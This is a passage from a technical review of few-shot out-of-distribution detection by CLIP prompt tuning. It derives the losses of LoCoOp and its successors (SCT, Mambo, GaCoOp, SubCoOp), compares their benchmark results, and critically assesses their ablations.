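which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log M$, when all classes have the same. The patch in the example has an entropy of about 0.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), against a maximum of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The extra loss is the negative entropy, averaged over the background patches, and it joins CoOp's cross-entropy with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25:

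$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = -\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{i \in J} H(p_i).$$

Minimising this loss maximises the entropy. The image encoder is frozen, so the patch features stay fixed and training can flatten the probabilities only by changing the class prompts. As in CoOp, the prompts share 16 context vectors, so changing these vectors affects every class.

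The derivative of $-H(p_i)$ shows which way each prompt turns. With respect to the similarity $s_{m,i}$ it is

$$\frac{\partial(-H)}{\partial s_{m,i}} = \frac{p_i(m)}{\tau}\,\big(\log p_i(m) + H(p_i)\big).$$

Training lowers the patch's similarity to a class if that class's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the class probabilities, and raises it otherwise. For the example patch, $e^{-0.77}$ is 0.46, so only boat is above the threshold. Training makes the patch less similar to boat and more similar to car, cat and dog, with the largest change for boat. If a small step lowers the similarity to boat from 0.220 to 0.216, the similarity to car rises to 0.212, cat to 0.191 and dog to 0.181, and the entropy grows from 0.77 to 0.90.

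Miyai and colleagues describe the method as pushing background features away from the text vectors of the ID classes, but here the similarity to dog, the photograph's own class, goes up. This is typical of the patches that the rule selects. The method pushes a patch away from a class only if that class's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the patch's class probabilities. No more than $e^{H}$ classes can have a probability that high, because the probabilities sum to 1. A class that ranks below place 200 can therefore be pushed away only if $e^{H}$ is above 200, which requires an entropy above 5.3 nats out of a possible 6.9. The probabilities on such a patch are already nearly flat, so little is left to correct.

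Reducing accidental class matches in the background of one photograph mostly helps by reducing them in other photographs. Suppose an image of a mailbox includes a lawn that CLIP matches best with several breeds of dog. Mailbox ranks far down among the lawn's matches, so the lawn counts as background, and the loss lowers its similarity to those breeds. An unfamiliar photograph of a meadow then matches them less well too. The global feature is a weighted sum of patch features, so if no class stands out on the patches, none is likely to stand out in the whole image, and the MCM score stays near its minimum. GL-MCM benefits more directly because it uses the highest softmax value over all patches, and the loss lowers that value for patches that resemble a class by accident.

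The original outlier exposure loss would change the prompts somewhat differently. Its derivative is $(p_m - 1/M)/\tau$, so on the example patch it would raise dog more strongly than any other class, because dog is furthest below 25%. The entropy loss has little effect on classes with tiny probabilities and acts mainly on the ones competing for the patch. It also weights every background patch equally in the average. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* criticizes this equal weighting, arguing that background patches contribute unequally to training.

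### Results on the standard benchmark

Miyai and colleagues tested LoCoOp with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and the four usual OOD datasets. The table gives FPR95 using the GL-MCM score.

| FPR95 (%), GL-MCM | Untuned CLIP | LoCoOp, 1 shot | CoOp, 16 shots | LoCoOp, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 15.18 | 24.61 | 14.60 | 16.05 |
| SUN | 30.42 | 25.62 | 28.48 | 23.44 |
| Places | 38.85 | 34.00 | 36.49 | 32.87 |
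| Textures | 57.93 | 49.86 | 43.13 | 42.28 |
| Average | 35.47 | 33.52 | 30.67 | 28.66 |

With one image per class, LoCoOp is on average two points better than untuned CLIP, while CoOp is a point worse. LoCoOp also beats NPOS, which fine-tunes CLIP on the whole ImageNet training set with artificial outliers and reaches 36.86%. At 16 shots, LoCoOp is two points better than CoOp in FPR95, and its AUROC is 93.52%, compared with 91.82% for CoOp. With MCM instead of GL-MCM, the gain over CoOp at 16 shots is a little larger in FPR95 (2.9 points) and smaller in AUROC (about 0.8 points).

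All of the improvement over CoOp comes from SUN and Places, where FPR95 falls by 5.0 and 3.6 points. It hardly changes on Textures and rises by 1.5 points on iNaturalist. One would expect this pattern from training on backgrounds, but part of the gain comes from Places, whose labels are unreliable.

On iNaturalist, where the labels are cleaner, LoCoOp has a higher (worse) FPR95 than untuned CLIP. With one shot, it wrongly accepts 24.61% of the plant photographs, against 15.18% for untuned CLIP. At 16 shots the gap has nearly closed, and LoCoOp's AUROC is slightly higher (96.86% against 96.71%). One image per class seems to be enough to make the prompts better at rejecting landscapes, but not enough to preserve CLIP's ability to reject plants.

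The published scores are averages over three runs, according to the code page of Miyai and colleagues. One-shot results can vary by a few points between runs, so one-shot LoCoOp's two-point advantage over untuned CLIP is uncertain. One-shot LoCoOp leads one-shot CoOp by three points with GL-MCM and by more than four with MCM. Near-OOD images are a harder test for LoCoOp than these four sets.

### How much the settings matter

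The value of $K$ determines how much of each image serves as an outlier, and Miyai and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1,000. At $K = 0$ every patch counts as background, including those that show the object, so the entropy loss flattens the predictions for the same patches that cross-entropy pushes toward the right class. At $K = 1{,}000$ no patch can rank low enough to count as background, and LoCoOp becomes CoOp. Both extremes did worse than the chosen value of 200.

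A good value of $K$ depends on roughly how many classes resemble each other, because the true class of a patch that shows part of the object may rank behind all its lookalikes. This rule of thumb is more useful than the sweep, since a user in the few-shot setting has no OOD images on which to try several values. On a task with 100 classes, $K = 200$ would select no patches, and the method would turn into CoOp without any warning. The method also becomes CoOp when the weight $\lambda$ is 0.

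Miyai and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing the patches:

- the rank rule described above, with $K = 200$;
- a probability rule, under which a patch is background if the true class has a probability below $1/M$;
- an entropy rule, which looks at how flat the patch's probabilities are and puts the cut-off at half the maximum entropy.

The rank and probability rules performed about equally well, and the entropy rule did worse. One likely reason is that entropy ignores the image's label. A patch of sky that CLIP confidently matches with an aeroplane has low entropy whether the photograph's label is aeroplane or kite. The rank and probability rules treat that patch as background if the label is kite and as part of the object if the label is aeroplane. The entropy threshold is also hard to set in advance, whereas $K$ and $1/M$ are easy to interpret.

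LoCoOp also works when CLIP uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, instead of a Vision Transformer. Miyai and colleagues found that it again outperformed the methods they compared it with. ResNet-50 divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid, which gives 49 patch features instead of 196, each covering a larger area. An object and its surroundings will therefore share a patch more often, but LoCoOp evidently still works with the coarser grid.

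### What the extra loss costs

LoCoOp adds little computation to CoOp. It trains the same context vectors, and CLIP's image encoder already produces the patch features. Comparing 196 patches with 1,000 prompts takes about 100 million multiplications per image, less than 1% of the work of running ViT-B/16 on that image. Miyai and colleagues' published code trains for 50 passes over the data. In the 16-shot setting, that means showing the model 800,000 images, fewer than the 1.28 million in a single pass through ImageNet.

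At test time, LoCoOp is as fast as CoOp, at 2.59 milliseconds per image, because it chooses patches and computes their entropy only during training.

LoCoOp loses some ID accuracy. On ImageNet-1K's validation images, 16-shot CoOp classifies 72.1% correctly and LoCoOp 71.7%, a difference of about 200 images out of 50,000. Miyai and colleagues suggest that backgrounds sometimes help with classification. Grass behind an animal makes it more likely that the animal is a dog, so prompts that no longer match grass lose a useful clue. They conclude that a strong ID classifier is not always a good OOD detector.

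The explanation is plausible, but the rule for choosing patches makes it less direct than it sounds. If the grass in a photograph of a dog matches dog breeds well, the true breed ranks among the first 200 and LoCoOp does not select the patch. The dog prompts can lose their link to grass only through photographs of other things, such as a mailbox on a lawn. A simpler explanation is that the same few vectors are now trained on two losses instead of one, so some drop in accuracy would be unsurprising even if backgrounds did not help. Miyai and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

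### Is there a theory behind it?

Miyai and colleagues cite two earlier pieces of theory in support. In one, *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied classifiers that rely on an object's surroundings. Their model has two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An image consists of object features $z_{\text{inv}}$ and environment features $z_e$, and both follow Gaussian distributions whose means depend on the class. The classifier is linear and is the best possible one for these distributions.

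They consider a classifier that uses the environment through a single number, $\mathbf{p}^{\top} z_e$, the component of the environment features along a direction $\mathbf{p}$. An OOD image then arrives that has such an environment and whose object features say nothing about either class. The theorem gives the probability that the classifier assigns to class 1:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(2\beta\,\mathbf{p}^{\top} z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right),$$

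where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\eta$ is the share of class 1 in the training data and $\beta$ is the fixed weight of the environment. The object has dropped out of the formula. If the classes are equally common and $\beta = 1$, an environment with $\mathbf{p}^{\top} z_e = 1.47$ is enough for a confidence of 95%. Any confidence between 0 and 1 is possible with a suitable environment, so a detector that relies on confidence can accept a boat as a waterbird because there is water around it.

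This result proves that such images exist when a classifier uses the environment, but it doesn't establish how common they are or that any training method avoids them. The closest match to LoCoOp's aim is a drawing of an ideal case in which the classifier uses only the object. In that case, the OOD images lie on the boundary between the classes and receive a probability of 0.5, the two-class version of the flat distribution that LoCoOp tries to produce on background patches. No theorem shows that flattening the probabilities on background patches leads to that ideal classifier.

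The model does not cover CLIP either. It has only two classes, no text encoder and no cosine similarity. Its classifier can take the optimal weights, while prompt tuning can only move 1,000 text vectors together through a few shared inputs. The experiments use ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. When Ming, Yin and Li strengthened the correlation between birds and their habitats from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of empty land and water scenes that the network accepted rose from 59.89% to 74.39%, though with a standard deviation of about 12 points over four runs. Untuned CLIP accepted only 5.87% in the related Waterbirds experiment of 2022, so it may be far less prone to this error.

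The paper also shows that a classifier that uses the environment can make fewer errors on ID images than the best one that ignores it. This part of the analysis does fit LoCoOp's results, since we would expect a small loss of ID accuracy if its prompts depend less on backgrounds.

The other theory comes from Ren and colleagues and concerns generative models, which estimate how probable an image is as a whole. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose that the probability of an image is the product of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$. One then trains a second model on perturbed ID images whose backgrounds survive and whose content does not. Both models give the background about the same probability, so it cancels in the ratio:

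$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{proxy}}(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_B)\,p_{\text{in}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{proxy}}(x_B)\,p_{\text{proxy}}(x_S)} \approx \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{proxy}}(x_S)}.$$

The argument and LoCoOp are both based on the idea that backgrounds make unfamiliar images harder to reject. But the argument assumes that background and content are independent, which is false in the case that concerns Miyai and colleagues, where grass and dogs appear together. LoCoOp also doesn't estimate the probability of images. Both theories therefore motivate the method without justifying it, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

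### Backgrounds as outliers in ordinary classifiers

Image classifiers unrelated to CLIP offer a separate test of whether backgrounds can replace unfamiliar images. A month after LoCoOp, *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (Pei, 2023) used a similar idea to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The method applies the network's classifier to every position of its last feature map. It treats positions where the true class gets a probability below 5% as OOD examples and those above 95% as ID examples, and ignores the rest. A separate output learns to tell the two groups apart, and its value for the whole image is the detection score.

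On the standard benchmark this brought the average FPR95 to 31.89%, compared with 66.95% for the same type of network scored by its largest softmax probability. The method trains the whole network on the full training set, so the figure is not comparable with few-shot results, but it does show that backgrounds carry a usable signal without CLIP's text encoder. The signal is weaker on ImageNet-O, which is deliberately difficult. Pei reports an FPR95 of 79.80% there, better than the plain softmax score (93.85%) but worse than ReAct (72.85%) and ViM (76.00%), two methods that train on no outliers.

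Pei also found that giving too much weight to the outlier loss, which trains the model to reject backgrounds, can harm both classification and OOD detection. In a test with CIFAR-10 as ID data and Places as OOD data, raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 lowered ID accuracy from 94.17% to 91.36% and increased the FPR95 from 7.44% to 10.80%.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a classifier that is already trained and fine-tune it. They select the positions where the true class has a probability below a threshold $\delta$, which is 1% for their ImageNet tests, and shrink the feature vectors $z_i$ found there:

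$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LF}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \max\big(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 - \mu,\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected positions and $\mu$ is the length below which a vector incurs no penalty. An ordinary classifier computes class scores as a linear function of the feature vector, so a shorter vector generally gives smaller differences between classes and a less confident prediction. Unfamiliar images tend to produce unusually strong features, and after fine-tuning on backgrounds their features became shorter too.

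They tested ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and the same four OOD collections. With the ReAct score, which limits extreme feature values before computing the energy, fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 from 44.06% to 31.83%. It also helped with four other scores, and with the plain softmax score it lowered the FPR95 from 68.28% to 41.60%. As with LoCoOp, detection improved for scenery but not for plants. With ReAct, the FPR95 fell from 47.55% to 25.93% on SUN and from 47.21% to 36.80% on Places, but rose from 30.60% to 34.62% on iNaturalist. On Textures it fell considerably, to 29.98%, but three other methods did much better, the best reaching 7.97%.

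Ye and colleagues give some direct evidence that backgrounds resemble unfamiliar images. In a two-dimensional map of features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, background features lie close to those of iSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and away from the ten classes. iSUN is a favourable choice of OOD data for this comparison because backgrounds usually consist of scenes too.

Their loss could not be carried over to prompt tuning. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each vector, so shortening a feature does not change any of CLIP's similarities, and LoCoOp freezes the image encoder anyway. LoCoOp therefore moves the class prompts relative to fixed background features. This takes less compute to train, but it depends on how well CLIP's patch features separate an object from its surroundings.

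## What if the patches taken for background are not background?

LoCoOp selects background patches using the same class prompts it is training. At every step, it picks the patches where the image's true class ranks below 200th and adjusts the prompts with an extra loss that flattens the class probabilities on those patches. It then uses the adjusted prompts to select patches at the next step. If the prompts describe a class poorly, LoCoOp will select parts of the object as background, and the extra loss will treat them as examples of something unfamiliar.

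Suppose a photograph shows a toaster, and one smooth metal patch on its side matches "refrigerator" best, with "toaster" ranked below more than 200 classes. The entropy loss lowers the patch's similarity to refrigerator and slightly raises its similarity to most other classes, including toaster, so it does little harm to the toaster prompt. But shiny metal is good evidence for a refrigerator, and photographs of real refrigerators will score lower if their prompt stops matching it. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, so a few such losses can cause many more OOD images to be accepted as ID.

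### Evidence that selection fails on uncertain images

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tuned CLIP with CoOp on 16 images per class and marked the patches in ImageNet photographs that LoCoOp's rule picks as background. In their examples, large parts of the selected area lie on the object itself, and the selection gets worse as the probability that the tuned model gives the true class falls. They connect the problem to poor calibration, meaning that the probabilities CLIP-like models give do not match how often the models are right. The handful of pictures shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

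Yu and colleagues tuned a model with LoCoOp on four images per class, then used it to compute the probability of the true class for 64 other images of each class. They made one training set from the images with the highest probabilities in each class and another from those with the lowest, and trained LoCoOp from scratch on each. The detector trained on the low-probability images had a clearly higher FPR95.

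This fits the explanation that uncertain images supply bad patches, but it has another possible cause. The hardest of 64 images for a model are likely to be unusual ones, where the object is tiny or hidden, or even the label is wrong. Cross-entropy training on such images could weaken the class prompts even without the background loss. Training CoOp, which uses no patches, on the same two sets would show how much of the difference comes from the patches, but Yu and colleagues trained only LoCoOp on them.

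### Giving uncertain images less say

Their method, Self-Calibrated Tuning (SCT), keeps LoCoOp's rule for choosing patches and changes how much each image contributes to the two losses. Let $p$ be the probability that the current model gives the image's true class, computed from the global feature. The loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCT}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} + \lambda\, p\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}},$$

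where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}$ is LoCoOp's negative entropy on the selected patches. An image with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.1 on classification and $0.9\lambda$ on the background loss. With $p = 0.3$, the weights are 0.7 and $0.3\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the value for 16 shots, the background loss weighs 1.8 times as much as classification on the confident image and 0.09 times as much on the uncertain one. In LoCoOp this ratio is the same for every image.

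The weights are meant to make the model concentrate on classifying hard images, whose supposed background patches may not be background, and learn to reject backgrounds using the images it classifies confidently. Lowering the classification weight on confident images should also keep the model from becoming overconfident. The weights add no parameters and almost no computation. Yu and colleagues measured 0.96 seconds per training step for both SCT and LoCoOp, and 0.70 for CoOp.

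The formula has a side effect. Because $p$ depends on the prompts, the gradient also passes through the weights, unless the code treats them as constants. The background loss is a negative number, so $p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}$ gets smaller as $p$ grows, which rewards the model for classifying the image more confidently. Take $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and background patches with an average entropy of 3 nats. The derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is

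$$\log p - \frac{1-p}{p} - \lambda H \approx -0.22 - 0.60 = -0.82,$$

compared with $-1/p \approx -1.11$ for ordinary cross-entropy. The push towards a more confident classification would thus be about three quarters of its usual strength, whereas the weights alone suggest that it almost disappears.

SCT does lower the FPR95. In Yu and colleagues' own runs on ImageNet-1K, with the GL-MCM score, it beat LoCoOp at every number of shots they tried, by 3.9 points at one shot, 2.2 at two, 1.5 at four and 3.0 at sixteen. The AUROC barely moved, rising from 93.10% to 93.37% at 16 shots and falling slightly at four. ID accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.77% for SCT and 71.43% for LoCoOp with 16 shots. To find out which weight matters, Yu and colleagues applied each one separately:

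| Average FPR95 (%) | 1 shot | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp, no weights | 34.94 | 29.47 |
| $1-p$ on classification only | 31.14 | 29.30 |
| $p$ on the background loss only | 31.90 | 28.94 |
| Both (SCT) | 31.09 | 26.47 |

With one shot, the classification weight alone produces nearly all of the gain. That version keeps the patches of uncertain images at full weight in the background loss, so discounting bad patches cannot explain the improvement. With 16 shots, neither weight has much effect alone, but together they lower the FPR95 by three points. Yu and colleagues offer no theory for this and say they chose linear weights for simplicity. Power, logarithmic and trigonometric weights also beat LoCoOp, with FPR95s of 27.06% to 27.34% at 16 shots, so the shape of the weights matters little.

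Another result raises a similar doubt. SCT lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 from 15.30% to 12.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.66% to 60.74% on CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues write that they set the rank cut-off $K$ to 200 in all experiments. If this includes CIFAR, with its 10 or 100 classes, LoCoOp would select no patches and would be the same as CoOp. SCT would then be CoOp with a weighted classification loss, yet it would still have the lower FPR95.

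SCT is not designed to select better patches, and Yu and colleagues never count how many of the selected patches lie on the object. They measured calibration more directly, sorting ImageNet's validation images into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The gap was smaller for SCT than for LoCoOp at 1, 2, 4 and 16 shots. This supports their claim that $p$ becomes a more reliable guide during training, but they measured calibration on whole images, not patches.

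### A separate prompt for the background

*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes Mambo, which changes how background patches are selected. LoCoOp and SCT rely on class prompts to find the background and use the same cut-off for every image. Mambo addresses both faults.

Mambo adds a background prompt $t^b = [b_1, \dots, b_L]$, made of 64 learnable vectors and no class name. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns it into a text vector $g^b$, and each patch gets a background similarity $b_i = \cos(F(v_i), g^b)$. One prompt serves all images and all classes, so a poor class prompt does not affect this similarity. It also has no information about what a particular image shows, so Mambo brings the class prompts back in to correct it:

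$$b_i' = b_i\,\big[(1-p) + p\,\Delta_i\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{\max_j s_{y,j} - s_{y,i}}{\max_j s_{y,j} - \min_j s_{y,j}}.$$

Here $s_{y,i}$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and the image's true class $y$. The factor $\Delta_i$ is 0 for the patch that looks most like the class and 1 for the one that looks least like it. As in SCT, $p$ is the probability of the true class and sets the weight of the correction.

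For example, a patch of feathers and a patch of grass in a photograph of a hen might both have a background similarity of 0.20. Their similarities to "hen" are 0.28 and 0.18, and across the image this similarity ranges from 0.16 to 0.30. Then $\Delta_i$ is 0.14 for the feathers and 0.86 for the grass. If the model is confident, with $p = 0.9$, the corrected background similarities are 0.05 for the feathers and 0.17 for the grass, so the two patches are well separated. If $p = 0.3$, they are 0.15 and 0.19, closer to the original 0.20.

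A patch then counts as background if its corrected similarity is above a threshold that varies by image:

$$\theta = \bar{b} - \alpha\,(2p-1)\,\sigma_b,$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation over the image's patches, and $\alpha = 1$. At $p = 0.9$ the threshold lies 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and at $p = 0.3$ it lies 0.4 above. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, Mambo would select about 154 of the 196 patches in the first case and about 68 in the second. The reasoning resembles SCT's. A model that already recognises the class can afford to learn from more background, and a model that does not should concentrate on the object.

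That reasoning doesn't account for how much background an image contains. Photographs that CLIP classifies confidently often show a large, clear object, and a rule that takes three quarters of the patches as background will then include some of the object. The correction cannot prevent this, because $\Delta_i$ compares patches only within one image. Some patches always look least like the class, even if the object fills the frame.

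Training uses SCT's weighted loss, with the new patch selection in place of LoCoOp's. It is unclear from the formulas how the background prompt learns. The prompt affects the loss only by determining which patches lie above the threshold, and this yes-or-no choice passes no gradient back. The entropy on the chosen patches depends only on the class prompts. Yet the paper's heat maps show the learned prompt responding to grass and branches around a hen, so either it was trained in some way the formulas don't show, or its starting point was already useful.

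At test time, Mambo uses a score from Local-Prompt. It adds the MCM score to the average of the ten largest patch probabilities, with the background similarity as an extra term in the softmax denominator. Mambo performed better with this score than with MCM or GL-MCM. The background term can hardly explain the improvement, because at temperature 1 it is one of 1,001 terms of similar size, and raising a patch's background similarity by 0.2 lowers its probabilities by only about 0.02%. The improvement seems more likely to come from averaging ten patches instead of relying on the best one.

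The component ablation uses 16 shots on ImageNet-1K, with standard deviations over repeated runs:

| FPR95 (%) | iNaturalist | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background prompt only | 10.42 | 23.89 | 27.55 ± 0.89 |
| With the similarity correction | 16.41 | 20.01 | 27.06 ± 0.70 |
| With the varying threshold | 11.99 | 24.29 | 27.44 ± 0.80 |
| Mambo (all three) | 13.10 | 18.65 | 25.31 ± 0.30 |

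The paper reports separate gains of 1.78% and 0.40% for the two additions. These are relative reductions, equal to only 0.49 and 0.11 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The full method is 2.2 points better than the background prompt alone, so the gain appears only when both additions are present. The correction lowers FPR95 by almost four points on SUN (landscapes) but raises it by six on iNaturalist (plants), much as LoCoOp's extra loss did at one shot.

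The ablation has no version without the background prompt. The closest comparison is SCT, which reached 27.78% in the same paper's runs, practically the same as Mambo with only the background prompt. Using a background prompt instead of the class prompts to identify background therefore brings no visible benefit by itself, although the two methods also use different scores.

Mambo normally trains about 41,000 parameters, five times as many as LoCoOp or SCT. With eight vectors in the class prompt and eight in the background prompt, it trains about 8,200, the same as they do. Its FPR95 is then 26.46%, which is 1.3 points better than SCT, compared with a 2.5-point advantage for the full method. Another experiment applied the threshold adjustment only to low-confidence images and used the ordinary cut-off for the rest. FPR95 was 26.08%, compared with 25.31% for the full method, but the restricted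 version had a standard deviation of 1.23 points, so the difference may be chance.

The paper's direct evidence for better patch selection consists of example images. It compares the patches selected by Mambo and SCT for a tench, a hen, a scarf and an American robin, and Mambo's look cleaner. In one tench photograph, the correction reclassifies the hand holding the fish as background and removes noise from the trees. The paper also shows failures, where the object resembles its surroundings or has no distinctive features. It doesn't count correct selections over many images, so better selection can only be inferred from the detection scores.

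### When the two losses pull in different directions

Tong, Song and Lai (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gradient Aligned Context Optimization*, address the same problem without changing the patches. They argue that when CLIP mistakes part of the object for background, the background loss and the classification loss push the context vectors in opposite directions. Their method, GaCoOp, compares the gradients of the two losses at every step and removes the conflict.

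Let $G_i$ be the gradient of the classification loss and $G_o$ the gradient of the background loss. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, GaCoOp updates the prompts with $G_i$. Otherwise it first removes the part of $G_i$ that runs against $G_o$:

$$G = \begin{cases} G_i & \text{if } G_i \cdot G_o \ge 0,\\[4pt] G_i - \dfrac{G_i \cdot G_o}{\lVert G_o\rVert^2}\,G_o & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

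Suppose there are only two parameters, with $G_i = (3, 1)$ and $G_o = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so they conflict. LoCoOp adds a quarter of $G_o$ to $G_i$, which gives $(2.75, 1.25)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against that gradient lowers the classification loss by $9.5\eta$ but raises the background loss by $1.5\eta$. GaCoOp uses $(2, 2)$, which lowers the classification loss by $8\eta$ and leaves the background loss unchanged. In general, GaCoOp never raises either loss when the steps are small.

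Another, more basic difference from LoCoOp is that the rule never adds $G_o$ to the update. The background loss can cancel part of a classification step, but it cannot move the prompts itself. A wrongly chosen patch therefore does less harm than in LoCoOp, but a correctly chosen one also does less good, since the background loss falls only when a classification step happens to lower it. The rule also favours the less reliable gradient. When part of the object is mistaken for background, the case that worries Tong and colleagues, $G_o$ is the wrong gradient, and GaCoOp removes the part of the correct classification gradient that conflicts with it.

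With one shot, GaCoOp had an average FPR95 of 29.59% on the standard benchmark, compared with 40.17% for LoCoOp. With four shots, the averages were 29.40% and 36.95%. These margins probably overstate GaCoOp's advantage. The CoOp baselines in the same table equal the MCM results of Miyai and colleagues, which suggests that the table's baselines were scored with MCM. Miyai and colleagues got 33.52% for one-shot LoCoOp with GL-MCM. Tong and colleagues do not name the score they used for GaCoOp. At four shots, Yu and colleagues measured 29.42% for plain LoCoOp with GL-MCM, almost the same as GaCoOp's result.

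With four shots, GaCoOp classified 69.63% of ImageNet's images correctly, compared with 69.38% for CoOp and 69.19% for LoCoOp. A method that follows the classification gradient almost everywhere should improve accuracy, though the gain of a quarter of a point over CoOp is small. GaCoOp took 1 hour 48 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 21 minutes for LoCoOp.

In their ablation section, Tong and colleagues only replace the image encoder with ResNet-50, which gives a four-shot FPR95 of 33.74% for GaCoOp and 45.62% for LoCoOp. They do not test the method without the projection while keeping everything else the same, and they do not report how often the gradients conflict or whether they conflict more often on images with badly chosen patches. Their claim that the projection addresses poor patch selection is therefore supported only by argument.

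### Separating class and background by geometry

LoCoOp and SCT learn from a patch only through its class probabilities, which reduce its 512 feature values to a list of similarities. Sayem and Ibrahim (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want the prompts to also reflect the directions of the features. They build on earlier findings that CLIP's features for a given set of classes occupy only a few of the available dimensions.

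Their method, SubCoOp, puts the 16 context vectors side by side in a matrix $W$. All the weighted sums of these vectors form a 16-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional space. Any patch feature $f_i$ splits into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it:

$$P_W f_i = W(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top} f_i, \qquad P_{W^\perp} f_i = f_i - P_W f_i.$$

SubCoOp sorts the patches with LoCoOp's rank rule, with the cut-off at place 100 for ImageNet-1K. It then adds two losses, one for the set $J$ of background patches and one for the set $J'$ of all the others:

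$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sub-ID}} = \sum_{i \in J'} \frac{\lVert P_{W^\perp} f_i\rVert}{\lVert f_i\rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Sub-OOD}} = \sum_{i \in J} \frac{\lVert P_{W} f_i\rVert}{\lVert f_i\rVert}.$$

These ratios are the sine and cosine of the angle between a patch and the subspace. Training adjusts the context vectors so that class patches lie close to the subspace and background patches are perpendicular to it. The total loss also includes LoCoOp's entropy term. It uses SCT's weights, which are $1-p$ for the classification term and $p$ for the other three terms.

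The two new losses start from very different positions. If a feature had a random direction, a 16-dimensional subspace would hold about 16/512 of its squared length, so the cosine would be about 0.18 and the sine about 0.98. Background patches would then nearly satisfy their loss before training, and class patches would be almost as far from satisfying theirs as possible. This agrees with the ablation:

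| 16 shots, ImageNet-1K | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy loss with SCT's weights | 28.23 | 93.16 |
| Adding the class-patch loss | 26.89 | 93.74 |
| Adding the background-patch loss | 27.33 | 93.45 |
| Adding both (SubCoOp) | 25.47 | 94.07 |

The standard deviations of these FPR95 figures are between 0.95 and 1.57 points, so the order of the two middle rows is uncertain. The 2.8-point gain from using both losses together is more reliable. The geometric losses supplement the entropy loss, which flattens the probabilities, but do not replace it. When Sayem and Ibrahim removed the entropy loss from SubCoOp, the average FPR95 rose to 34.00%, and on SUN it rose from about 19% to 34.36%.

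These losses have no obvious reason to work. The context vectors are inputs to the text encoder, while patch features share a space with its outputs. Both have 512 numbers in ViT-B/16, which makes the projection possible, but CLIP's pre-training did not make a direction in one space mean the same thing in the other. Prompt training has to create that correspondence while also using the same vectors to describe classes. SubCoOp's ID accuracy is 70.57%, compared with 71.93% for CoOp and 71.72% for SCT, so it classifies about 680 fewer of the 50,000 validation images correctly than CoOp does. This is the lowest accuracy among the tuned methods Sayem and Ibrahim list, though they call it comparable.

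The paper's default loss weights also seem to be in the wrong order, which matters to anyone reproducing the method. The listed defaults are 0.25, 2 and 5 for the class-patch, background-patch and entropy terms, but the best results in the paper's own sweeps come at 2, 5 and about 0.2. Performance already declines when the entropy weight reaches 1.

SubCoOp does not correct the selection of patches, and two of its losses depend on the rank rule. An object patch mistaken for background is left out of the class-patch loss and wrongly included in the background-patch loss. SCT's weights reduce this problem on uncertain images. Sayem and Ibrahim varied the cut-off from 0 to 1,000 and got their best detection scores between 100 and 400. They took this as a sign of more accurate selection, but they did not check the patches themselves.

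They added the two geometric losses to other methods and scored all of them with GL-MCM. The FPR95 fell from 30.92% to 28.81% for CoOp and from 30.02% to 27.72% for LoCoOp. The comparison also included SCT and OSPCoOp. OSPCoOp, by Xu and colleagues, finds the object with a separate, pre-trained segmentation model instead of relying on CLIP's own judgement of what is background. It then uses inpainting, which fills in parts of an image artificially, to produce surrogate outliers.

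Without the geometric losses, OSPCoOp had an FPR95 of 25.54%, 4.5 points lower than LoCoOp and 2.7 lower than SCT. This is the best hint in these experiments that separating object from background more cleanly would help, though the inpainted images may contribute something that better patches alone would not. Adding the geometric losses lowered FPR95 by another 0.9 points, which is less than OSPCoOp's standard deviation of 1.1. OSPCoOp takes five to six times as long to train as LoCoOp, mainly because of the inpainting. One could also easily check the other methods by using a segmentation model to count how many of their chosen patches fall on the object.

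## Can a prompt learn to describe what does not belong?

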